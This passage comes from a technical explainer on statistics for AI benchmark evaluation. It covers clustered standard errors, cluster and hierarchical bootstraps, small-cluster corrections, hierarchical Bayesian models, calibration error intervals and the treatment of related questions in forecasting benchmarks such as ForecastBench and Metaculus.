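| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The squares give the ordinary variance, SE₀² = 3/(11 × 12) = 0.023, so the ordinary standard error is 15 percentage points. The pairs add 5/144 = 0.035 to the variance, which raises the standard error to 24 points.

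A quicker way to calculate the clustered error is to sum the deviations within each cluster and square each sum, which gives the same result as adding the squares and the pairs. The squared sums here are 4, 0 and 4. Adding these, taking the square root and dividing by n gives √8/12, or 23.6 points. (The small difference arises because the ordinary variance divides by n − 1 instead of n.) The clustered error therefore depends only on how far each cluster as a whole lies from the average.

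For a calibration test, the analyst replaces the deviations with the forecast errors yᵢ − pᵢ, adds them up within each cluster, and computes

z = (sum of all errors) / √(sum of the squared cluster totals).

In the example of 500 items with a 10% forecast, 30 templates had no failures, seven had two, seven had three and six had five. The expected number was one per template, so the cluster totals (observed minus expected failures) are −1, 1, 2 and 4. Across all 50 templates, these totals sum to 15 and their squares sum to 161, which gives z = 15/√161 = 1.18. The ordinary test gave 2.24, and the design effect with ρ = 0.2 gave 1.34.

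Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains the same math problems in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
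| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

The last column divides the number of questions by the design effect, which is the square of the ratio. RACE-H is the least clustered of the three because it has only about three questions per passage, compared with 16 in DROP. After the correction, it is more informative than DROP, although it has little more than a third as many questions. Miller concludes that Meta's published intervals for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests were probably too narrow.

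### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models answer the same questions, the analyst can apply the formula to the difference dᵢ between their scores on each question:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄) ),

where the sum again runs over pairs from the same cluster, this time including each item paired with itself.

Suppose a second model takes the reading test and gets one fewer question right on passage A and one fewer on passage B. It scores 33%, which is 16.7 points below the first model. The standard error of this difference is 30 points if the two clustered errors are treated as independent, but 6.8 points under the paired formula, because both models do well on A and get nothing right on C. The ordinary paired error is higher, at 11 points, because the two lost questions fall in different passages, which is likely to be luck with only three passages.

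Pairing and clustering can also have opposite effects on the standard error of a difference. In an invented example, Miller compares two models that score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM. With ordinary standard errors of 0.9 points each, the gap looks real, with a z of about 2.1. Pairing alone would raise z further, but treating the ten translations of each problem as a cluster raises the standard error of the difference to 1.7 points and lowers z to 1.6.

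### Resampling whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation:

1. From the C clusters in the test, draw C at random with replacement. Some clusters will appear twice or more and others not at all. Every item of a drawn cluster comes with it.
2. Calculate the statistic of interest on the resampled data, for example the gap between the failure rate and the average forecast.
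3. Repeat both steps several thousand times.
4. Use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

If the interval for the calibration gap excludes zero, the analyst rejects the hypothesis that the forecaster is calibrated. Resampling single items instead of clusters would break up the pairs and give the ordinary standard error.

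The reading test is small enough that we can list every resample. Three passages can be drawn in order, with replacement, in 27 equally likely ways, and the resulting scores have a standard deviation of 23.6 points, exactly what the shortcut formula gave. The bootstrap therefore adds little for a simple average, and Miller considers it unnecessary there. It is useful for statistics without a convenient formula, such as expected calibration error.

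A time horizon is another such statistic. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. It fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

to the model's results, where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The suite had about 170 tasks until January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged it to 228. They come in about 80 families of similar tasks, and a task from a family of k gets a weight of 1/√k, so that large families don't dominate.

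METR computes its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples families, then tasks within each drawn family, then attempts at each drawn task. After each round, it recalculates the weights and refits the curve.

| Level | What the bootstrap redraws | Which uncertainty it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Families | about 80 groups of tasks | The suite might have included other kinds of work |
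| Tasks | 1 to 20 per family | The same kind of work might have come as other tasks |
| Attempts | usually 8 per task | The model might have acted differently on the same task |

The number of attempts overstates how much information they provide. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. For the tasks with consistent outcomes, one attempt was as informative as six.

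An analyst who left out the top level would get a narrower interval, valid for other tasks from the same 80 families. Resampling at all three levels makes the interval slightly too wide, because a family's average already reflects which tasks it happens to contain, and resampling the tasks again counts some of that variation twice. On the reading test, resampling the questions within each passage as well as the passages themselves raises the standard error from 23.6 to 25 points.

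Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon in March at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is so high because the suite has few long tasks. None takes a human more than 30 hours, so 66 hours is an extrapolation, and in May METR added a warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in January, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

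The wide overlap between these two intervals is only weak evidence that the models are equally capable. METR (2026) notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. METR bootstraps each model separately. A better way to compare two models would be to draw the same families and tasks for both in each resample and record the ratio of their horizons. This is the resampling counterpart of Miller's paired formula.

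The bootstrap also measures only the uncertainty that comes from what it resamples. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although for some tasks it is one person's result or an estimate. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty, the intervals widened by 14%. That calculation lets the errors of different tasks partly cancel. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3, and resampling tasks would not reveal the error.

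### Ten templates or two repositories

Both methods use the clusters in the test to estimate how much clusters vary. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured what happens when the test has few clusters.

Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns primary-school mathematics questions into templates and fills in each template many times with different details. A small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered every problem 64 times. For each design, Qiu then drew 1,000 test sets of 100 problems from this pool and used 16 answers per problem. Because the score on the whole pool was known, Qiu could count how often each interval contained it.

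| Design | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

Every design has 100 problems, so the ordinary interval is about 13.5 points wide in each row. With ten templates, the interval extends 6.7 points to either side of the score, but the score's standard deviation is 9.2 points. If the score is normally distributed, the interval contains its mean only 53% of the time. Templates account for about three quarters of the variation in how often the model solves a problem, so ten variants of one template give little more information than one variant.

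The bootstrap interval misses the true score much less often than the ordinary interval, but it still misses 15% of the time instead of 5%. One reason is that the clusters in a test are closer to their own average than to the true average, so their spread looks too small. For C clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (C − 1)/C of the correct one. The estimate is also noisy with so few clusters. When they happen to be similar, the interval is far too narrow, and this adds more misses than are avoided when the interval is too wide.

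A rough calculation shows that these two effects are large enough. Qiu's ten templates came from three levels of difficulty, in groups of four, three and three. If the bootstrap resamples within each level, its variance estimate averages about 70% of the true variance and is about as precise as one based on eight clusters. If the template effects are normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval then covers the true value about 85% of the time.

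Qiu's other benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Here the test sets had 40 tasks, and Qiu used results published by the developers of 129 systems. The cluster bootstrap's coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one.

With one repository, every resample contains the same 40 tasks, so all the resampled scores are identical and the interval is a single point. Miller's formula also gives a standard error of zero, because the deviations from the average add up to zero within the only cluster. With two repositories of 20 tasks each, a resample contains the first one twice, the second one twice, or one of each, so the percentile interval runs from the lower of the two repositories' scores to the higher. It contains the true score only if one repository is easier than average and the other is harder, which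 happens about half the time. An interval of 1.96 bootstrap standard errors on either side of the observed score is slightly wider, but if repository scores were normally distributed, it would still contain the true score only about 60% of the time.

Ignoring the clusters would have been safer. The ordinary interval for tasks from a single repository had 83% coverage because ρ is small on this benchmark (median 0.034). If the bootstrap gives a narrower interval than the ordinary formula, an analyst should suspect too few clusters before concluding that clustering is harmless.

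### Corrections that use only the test itself

Qiu mentions two standard corrections for a small number of clusters. One of them, CR2, enlarges each cluster's deviations to compensate for the cluster's own influence on the average. For an average over equal clusters, this multiplies the variance estimate by C/(C − 1), which exactly removes the bias. Analysts usually combine CR2 with Student's t distribution.

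In the reading test, CR2 raises the standard error from 23.6 to 28.9 points. With three clusters, the t distribution has two degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96. The interval extends 124 points to either side of 50%, past both ends of the scale. Such a wide interval is reasonable, since the three passages scored 100%, 50% and 0%. With 50 templates, CR2 raises the variance by only 2% and the multiplier is 2.01, so the two corrections hardly change the interval.

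The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster in the sample and randomly flips the signs of their errors. To test a forecast, the analyst adds up the errors in each cluster, then repeatedly flips the sign of each total at random and recalculates the test statistic, thousands of times. If the forecast is right and errors are equally likely in either direction, the original statistic should look like one of the recalculated ones. The p-value is the share of recalculated statistics at least as extreme as the original.

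C clusters have only 2^C patterns of signs, and each pattern has a mirror image that is equally extreme. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/2^C, which is 0.25 for three clusters and 0.06 for five, so the test needs at least six clusters to reject anything at the 5% level. When failures are rare, the errors are also lopsided. In the 500-item example, a template can have up to nine more failures than forecast but at most one fewer, so flipping the sign of any excess greater than one creates an error that could never occur.

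Both corrections improve coverage, but they depend on the clusters in the test. Neither works when all the tasks come from one repository, because C/(C − 1) is undefined and there is only one pattern and its mirror image.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A Bayesian model can give an interval even then, because it starts with assumptions about how much clusters vary. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue for such models when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies treating an average as normally distributed.) They found that ordinary 95% intervals covered the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, even when the questions were independent. If the model being evaluated gets every question right, both the ordinary and clustered standard errors are zero, because there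 are no deviations to add up.

In their statistical model for clustered questions, the evaluated model's overall success rate θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1). Given that rate, the results on questions within the cluster are independent. A larger d makes the clusters' success rates more similar, and ρ in this model is 1/(d + 1).

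To compute an interval, Bowyer and colleagues draw thousands of pairs of θ and d from their starting assumptions, weight each pair by how well it predicts the number of correct answers in each cluster, and take percentiles of the weighted values of θ. They tested this on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. On the small benchmarks, intervals based on the clustered standard error contained the true value less often than intended. Of the methods they tried, only the clustered Bayesian model was accurate at every size.

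This result is partly due to the simulation's design. The simulated data came from the same distributions that the Bayesian model assumes, so its intervals have the right coverage on average at any sample size. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models that tend to do well or badly, and Bayesian coverage generally stayed at or above that of the standard methods.

With only one or two clusters, the assumption about d largely determines how wide the interval is, whereas data from many clusters would correct it. The assumed gamma distribution gives d a 98% probability of being below 4, so ρ is almost certain to be above 0.2 before any data are considered. That suits GSM-Symbolic, where ρ is about 0.74, but not SWE-bench, where it is 0.034.

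HiBayES, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, fits hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluation results and can include several nested levels. The same caution applies to any level with only a few groups.

### Borrowing ρ from earlier results

If the test has too few clusters to estimate how much clusters vary, the analyst can estimate it from other data. Qiu estimated ρ this way and multiplied the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect.

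For GSM-Symbolic, the model's answers to templates from 15 questions outside the test gave ρ = 0.74. With ten problems per template, the multiplier is 2.77, which raises the ordinary standard error from 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the true 9.2. Coverage on the concentrated designs rose to between 93% and 98%. For SWE-bench, Qiu estimated ρ from ten of the published systems and applied it to the other 119. Coverage was 94% to 95%, even for tasks from a single repository.

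The correction did not work as well for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Estimates of ρ ranged from 0.00 to 0.61, depending on which 15 questions Qiu used. Sixteen attempts at a problem produce only one yes-or-no result, which gives less information about how templates differ. With 24 questions instead of 15, coverage rose to 88% and 82%. Qiu suspects that the simple multiplier may also leave out parts of the sampling plan that matter more for pass@16, and recommends labelling such intervals as uncalibrated.

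The same score matters for safety tests that measure whether an attacker succeeds at least once in many tries, so a multiplier that works for single attempts should be checked before it is applied to these tests.

A borrowed ρ must also come from a comparable model. The middle 90% of published SWE-bench systems had ρ between 0.007 and 0.073, which gives a multiplier between 1.1 and 2.0 for 40 tasks from one repository. Qiu showed that a typical system's ρ works for other systems on the same tasks, but did not show that it works for a new model that fails in different ways.

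The table shows the methods' results for the reading test, where the model answered 6 of 12 questions correctly. The borrowed ρ of 0.3 is invented for the example.

| Method | 95% interval for the score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary standard error | 20% to 80% |
| Clustered standard error | 3% to 97% |
| Cluster bootstrap, percentiles | 0% to 100% |
| CR2 with the t distribution | 0% to 100% |
| Bayesian model of Bowyer and colleagues | about 15% to 85% |
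| Ordinary error widened with ρ = 0.3 | 9% to 91% |

The last two intervals are narrower because they use outside information, so their reliability depends on that information. With so few clusters, a ρ borrowed from the same benchmark seems the best choice for a score based on single attempts, because the analyst can check its source. If no comparable results exist, CR2 at least shows the lack of evidence.

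### When the formula fits for another reason

A correction based on ρ can work well even if the items share no source. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, has no templates or other recorded sources, so Qiu grouped the problems by subject and difficulty into 35 cells. In one design, each test set contained all the problems from 12 of these cells. The formula predicted that sampling whole cells would multiply the score's standard deviation by 3.14, and the measured factor was 2.87. Widening the intervals accordingly raised their coverage from 58% to 95%.

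When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and difficulty levels the same in every test set, ordinary intervals had coverage of 99%. The score had varied because some test sets contained more hard problems than others. The design effect is an accounting identity that fits whenever the groups differ in average score, whatever the reason, so its fit doesn't show that problems in a cell share a hidden source.

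An evaluator can remove variation that comes from the mix of difficulty levels by holding that mix constant, but can reduce variation from shared templates only by adding more templates. Some of the clustering in SWE-bench comes from differences in difficulty. The median ρ fell from 0.034 to 0.012 after Qiu adjusted for how hard each task was for the other systems. In a calibration test, clustering by difficulty matters only to the extent that the forecasts don't already account for difficulty.

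### Choosing the number of sources in advance

It is cheaper to avoid having few clusters than to correct for it. Qiu's advice is to label the sources, fix the mix of subjects and difficulty, and then predict the precision of each possible design before running the test. If the test uses t of the T available sources and V of the N problems in each, the variance of the score is

Var = (1 − t/T) · σ_b²/t + (1 − V/N) · σ_w²/(tV) + σ_a²/(tV).

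Here σ_b² is the variance between sources, σ_w² the variance between problems from the same source, and σ_a² the variance that comes from the model's varying answers to the same problem. These are the three levels of METR's bootstrap. (If the problems come in several levels of difficulty, the formula applies to each level separately, and the weighted results add up.)

The factors in brackets account for the limited number of sources, as in the formula for tests that include a fraction of all templates. They matter a great deal when precision is measured relative to the score on the existing pool. On GSM-Symbolic, the full formula predicted that going from 100 templates to ten would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, the simple design effect predicted 2.77, and the measured factor was 3.52. These are medians over 20 ways of splitting the data, and for a single split the error ranged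 from −13% to +16%.

Suppose a team can use 100 problems and wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points. The formula predicts 2.6 points for 100 templates, 3.9 for 50, 6.4 for 20 and 9.1 for ten, so 50 templates with two problems each are enough. If the team had only 20 templates, doubling the problems per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by about 2%.

Clustering reduces precision less when ρ is small. Forty SWE-bench tasks from two repositories give about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random, and forty tasks split evenly among eight repositories give slightly more than forty drawn at random. Only ten repositories have at least five tasks, so a sample from eight of them represents nearly the whole pool evenly. However, choosing repositories with equal probability biases the score by 3 to 4 points because it gives small repositories more weight than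 they have in the full benchmark.

For comparisons between two models, Miller gives a formula for the number of questions. Detecting a true difference δ with 80% probability at the 5% level requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

independent questions. In this formula, ω² is the variance of the true difference between the models from question to question, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of each model's answers to the same question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. With ω² = 1/9, no variation between answers and a difference of 3 points, n is 969. For clustered questions, Miller replaces the three variances with versions that include the pairs within clusters. If clustering doubled them, the test would need 1,938 questions with the same number per cluster, and therefore twice as many clusters.

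Sampling more answers per question reduces only the terms that contain K. In Miller's example of a single model whose chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, six answers per question cut the variance of the score by 56% compared with one, and the largest possible reduction from adding answers is 67%.

All these plans require variance estimates. Reusing earlier results on the same benchmark takes the least computation. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems predicted the precision for a typical new system nearly as well as results from ten. Without earlier results, Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources. Qiu's pilot took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for one full test, so such a pilot is worthwhile only for a team that will reuse the estimate, for instance to test many versions of a model.

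The pilot must not share sources with the test. Qiu first split the GSM-Symbolic templates between pilot and test within each difficulty level, but later noticed that templates at different levels came from the same original questions, so most of the pilot's questions also appeared in the test in an easier or harder form. Splitting the templates by original question left the results for single attempts unchanged, but coverage for pass@16 with ten templates fell from 80% to 76%. Part of that drop may be because the new pilot had fewer distinct questions.

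## How should an AI model's stated confidence be tested on related questions?

A language model's stated confidence can vary widely from answer to answer, so a test of the overall average can miss a model that is too confident about some answers and too cautious about others. Researchers therefore compare the whole reliability diagram with the diagonal, or summarise the gaps in one number, but related questions distort both measures.

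### Why calibrated models have a calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts items into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps between stated and observed frequencies:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |ȳ_b − p̄_b|.

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b, ȳ_b is their observed failure rate and p̄_b is their average stated probability. Suppose a model predicts its own failures, stating a 10% chance of failure for 100 items, 40% for another 100 and 80% for another 100, with the same results as the forecaster in the first section. The last two columns show the average gap, in percentage points, that chance alone would produce if the model were calibrated.

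| Stated | Observed | Gap | Chance gap, independent items | Chance gap, clusters of ten with ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 40% | 41% | 1 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 68% | 12 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| ECE | | 5.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Even a calibrated model has an ECE above zero, because ECE averages absolute gaps and chance misses in opposite directions don't cancel. If the gaps are normally distributed, their average absolute size is 0.8 standard deviations. If all ten items of a template fall in the same bin, clustering multiplies that average by the square root of the design effect, which is √2.8 here. This raises the ECE expected of a calibrated model from 3.2 for independent items to about 5.4, slightly above this model's 5.0.

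Using more bins also raises the baseline. Fifteen bins are common, and with only 20 items in each, the baseline for independent items would be about 7 points.

### An interval for the calibration error

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, remove the baseline for independent items. They use squared gaps and estimate them from pairs of different items in the same bin:

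T = (1/n) Σ_b 1/(n_b − 1) · Σ e_i e_j, where e_i = y_i − p_i.

The inner sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in bin b. If the model is calibrated and the items are independent, each product averages zero, and so does T. In the example, T is 0.0031 and its square root is 5.5 points, compared with 7.0 points from simply squaring the gaps.

As items are added, the random error in T shrinks faster for a calibrated model, whose true error is zero, than for a miscalibrated one. To account for this, Sun and colleagues constructed an interval that includes zero whenever T is below the threshold that a calibrated model would rarely exceed.

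They checked this on simulated sets of 100 independent items. Their 90% intervals covered the true value about 90% of the time, but the ordinary bootstrap intervals covered it far too rarely when the calibration error was small. One reason is that a bootstrap sample contains some items more than once. Multiplying an item's error by its copy's error gives a square, which is never negative, so resampling brings back the bias T was designed to remove.

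The choice of interval can change the conclusion about a real model. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the estimated calibration error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, while Sun and colleagues' interval ran from 0 to 8.3%, which is consistent with perfect calibration.

Their guarantees assume independent items, and clustering biases T much as copies do. When two items share a cluster, the product of their errors averages ρp(1 − p) instead of zero. In the example, with clusters of ten and ρ = 0.2, T averages 0.0030 for a calibrated model, almost exactly the value observed. An analyst who assumed independence would put that about two standard deviations above zero. Leaving out pairs from the same cluster would restore an average of zero, but the interval would then need a new variance formula.

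### Consistency bands with a shared factor

A consistency band shows how far a calibrated model's reliability diagram would deviate from the diagonal by chance. The analyst simulates outcomes from the stated probabilities thousands of times, redraws the diagram each time, and marks the range that contains, say, 95% of the simulated curves at each stated probability. Dimitriadis and colleagues distinguish this from a confidence band, which surrounds the observed curve and shows where the true curve may lie.

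They also avoid choosing bins by hand. Their method merges neighbouring stated probabilities until the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. In one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, the method merged all values from 17% to 38% into one bin, and rain fell in 12.5% of those cases. They caution that both kinds of band assume the cases are independent, or at least exchangeable.

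The one-factor model offers a way to relax that assumption:

1. For each cluster c, draw a shared factor X_c from a standard normal distribution.
2. Give each item i in the cluster the failure probability Φ((Φ⁻¹(p_i) − √r · X_c)/√(1 − r)), where p_i is its stated probability and r the latent correlation.
3. Draw the outcomes independently with these probabilities and redraw the diagram.
4. Repeat many times and take percentiles at each stated probability.

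The simulated model remains calibrated. The table shows approximate 95% bands for the example, with ten templates of ten items in each bin. Setting r = 0.42 gives outcome correlations of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.24 in the three bins.

| Stated | Observed | Band, independent items | Band, shared factor for each template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 4% to 16% | 0% to 20% |
| 40% | 41% | 30% to 50% | 22% to 58% |
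| 80% | 68% | 72% to 88% | 66% to 94% |

The 68% is outside the first band and inside the second. These figures come from a normal approximation. A full simulation would also capture the skew, which stretches the bands towards 50%. The analyst could also compute ECE for each simulated diagram and count how often a calibrated model would do as badly as the observed one.

If each template contains items from several confidence bins, a chance effect on one template can move several points of the reliability diagram in the same direction. Three points below the diagonal may then have a single chance cause, and separate bands for each point don't show this. The analyst can check for it by counting how many simulated curves lie entirely on one side of the diagonal.

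The main weakness is that r has to come from earlier results or from a range of plausible values. If one factor affects all the items, even an r of 0.05 would leave the band at 80% stated confidence running from 66% to 91% with a million items.

### What resampling clusters leaves unsolved

Resampling whole clusters gives a confidence band without assuming a value for r. It keeps related items together, so the band widens as it should, provided there are many clusters. But in a benchmark with fifty templates, only two or three may lead the model to state 95% confidence, and the band at that level will be unreliable because it is based on so few clusters.

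Cluster resampling also doesn't fix the bias in the calibration error. For a calibrated model, the squared gaps in the original data come entirely from noise, and resampling adds nearly the same amount again. An interval for ECE built this way therefore tends to be too high. The bands from simulated outcomes are better for testing whether a model is calibrated, because they start from calibrated probabilities.

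Nor does a band around the pooled curve show whether the model is calibrated on any particular topic.

### A curve for each topic

Suppose a model states 80% confidence in each of 200 answers, 100 about economics and 100 about sport, and gets 65 of the economics answers and 95 of the sport answers right. The pooled diagram shows 160 correct answers out of 200, or 80%, which matches the stated confidence even though the model was overconfident by 15 points on economics and underconfident by 15 on sport. The pooled result would mislead someone who uses the model only for economics.

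Medical researchers have the same problem with patients grouped by hospital. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* illustrates its methods with a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, tested on 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals. Combining the smallest hospitals left 14 clusters, and the share of tumours that were malignant ranged from 16% to 72% across them.

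One method fits a smooth calibration curve for each hospital and then combines the curves at each of about 100 stated probabilities. At any such point, it treats the logit of a hospital's observed frequency as

logit(frequency) = μ + ν + ε,

where μ is the average over hospitals, ν is the hospital's own deviation, with standard deviation τ, and ε is sampling error. A confidence interval for μ describes the average hospital. A prediction interval also includes τ and describes a hospital that was not in the study.

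The confidence interval and the prediction interval can differ greatly. Suppose the average curve is exactly right at 80%, τ is 0.5, and each of the 14 hospitals has so many patients that sampling error is negligible. The confidence interval then runs from about 75% to 84%, and the prediction interval from 59% to 92%. Adding more hospitals would narrow the confidence interval towards a point but would hardly change the prediction interval.

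The second method, regression with random effects, pulls curves based on little data towards the common curve. In tests on synthetic patients, it gave the most accurate curves for single hospitals when samples were small. The first method, with splines as the smooth curves, gave the best average curve in 14 of 16 simulated scenarios. Its 95% prediction intervals had 95% coverage on average but did worse at extreme probabilities. Those simulations used 30 clusters with over 3,000 patients each, far more data than most AI evaluations have per topic.

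The clusters also need to be narrower than the topics. If the 100 economics questions are independent, a gap of 15 points is 3.75 standard deviations. If they all depend on whether a recession begins, and ρ is 0.2, the same gap is only 0.8 standard deviations. The analyst needs questions about several unrelated economic events to conclude that the model is overconfident about economics, rather than wrong about one recession.

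### Forecasts that hinge on one event

This problem is acute for AI systems that forecast real events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a system that has to predict in September 2024 what will happen in 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A good forecaster works out the probability under each winner and averages the two, but is much less likely to top the leaderboard than a forecaster who assumes one winner.

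Paleka and colleagues give a simple example in which a hidden fair coin decides whether every later coin flip has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads. One forecaster always says 2/3, another always says 1/3, and a third always says 1/2, which is the correct probability given what anyone knows. With enough flips, one of the first two forecasters almost always gets the best score, and the calibrated one comes second.

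A standard calibration test treats outcomes as independent, so it can wrongly reject a calibrated forecaster when they are correlated. Suppose a coin is equally likely to land heads 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and a forecaster who doesn't know which gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every flip. In 300 flips, she expects 150 heads but sees about 100 or about 200, which gives a z of about −5.8 or 5.8. The test will nearly always reject her, and about half the time it will pass a forecaster who said 2/3. The intraclass correlation is only 0.11, but all the flips form one cluster, so they are equivalent to at most nine independent flips. When the standard deviation accounts for this correlation, z is about −1 or 1, and the test no longer rejects her.

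One remedy would be to ask the model for separate forecasts under each election result and test only those whose condition came true. The election would then no longer push all the errors in the same direction, though its outcome would still count as one question. This works only for events the benchmark's designers foresee.

Questions can also be logically related. Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark that asks about each of 100 cardinals whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% looks perfectly calibrated, whoever wins. A better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the other 95 about 0.5% each. The observed frequency in her 10% bin is 20% if a front-runner wins and zero otherwise, so her ECE is about one point even if her probabilities are exactly right. It would take forecasts for many conclaves to show that her probabilities are right.

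### How ForecastBench treats related questions

*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with the public and with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Its nine question sources are prediction markets, forecasting platforms, and databases from which a program generates questions.

The generated questions follow a few templates. In a set of 6,402 questions that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 asked whether some type of conflict event would increase in some country. Another 509 asked whether a stock would close higher on a later date, and 52 asked whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature. A market crash would decide the answers to many of the stock questions at once, and a cold front would do the same for the temperature questions.

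ForecastBench scores a market question by subtracting the market price's squared error from the forecaster's. This cancels part of any shared shock, as happens when models are compared on the same prompts. The cancellation helps with comparing accuracy but not with testing calibration.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined how much evidence the market questions provide. The superforecasters had made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions had resolved. Their average squared error was 0.0173 lower than the market's (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354). The AI system Cassi beat the market by 0.0220 (0.0055 to 0.0403).

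Dominus computed these intervals by resampling questions individually. A design effect of 1.2 would extend the superforecasters' interval to zero. If the questions came in groups of three, a correlation of 0.11 between score differences in the same group would produce a design effect that large. Cassi's interval would reach zero at a design effect of about 1.8.

The overall ForecastBench score is the plain average of the market score and the database score. The superforecasters answered about nine times as many resolved database questions (521) as market questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) points out that the usual ways of separating calibration from the rest of the Brier score don't readily carry over to such unequal weights and mixed topics.

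The forecasters' errors are also related to one another. ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus found that the forecasts of 77 out of 531 entries had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. Whether those systems copied the price or reached it independently, a calibration test of their market forecasts largely measures the market's calibration, so agreement among them adds little evidence.

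### How Metaculus weights related questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for AI systems, called bots, and compares the best ones with professional forecasters. In 2024 Metaculus proposed giving related questions less weight. One of its examples was a group of 15 questions about which countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox. The first time a question appears, it counts fully, the second time half, the third time a third. In a group of N logically related questions, each gets the weight

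log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1).

The sum of the weights then replaces the number of questions in the standard error and in the t-test. If we treat a group's total weight as its effective sample size, we can calculate the intraclass correlation that the formula implies.

| Questions in group | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.1 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 0.30 |
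| 15 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.9 | 0.16 |

The formula assumes that questions in large groups are less closely related than questions in small ones, which need not be true. The total weight also grows without limit as the group gets larger, whereas with a fixed ρ it could never exceed 1/ρ. The formula is probably cautious enough for the small groups in these tournaments. Metaculus acknowledges that the choice of weights is partly subjective.

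The weights can change rankings considerably. One bot that had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms rose from 13th to 6th place when the three together counted as 1.5 questions. Metaculus also ran a weighted bootstrap and found, to its surprise, that the intervals were generally narrower than those from the t-test. The bootstrap draws questions individually, with probabilities proportional to their weights, so it doesn't keep related questions together.

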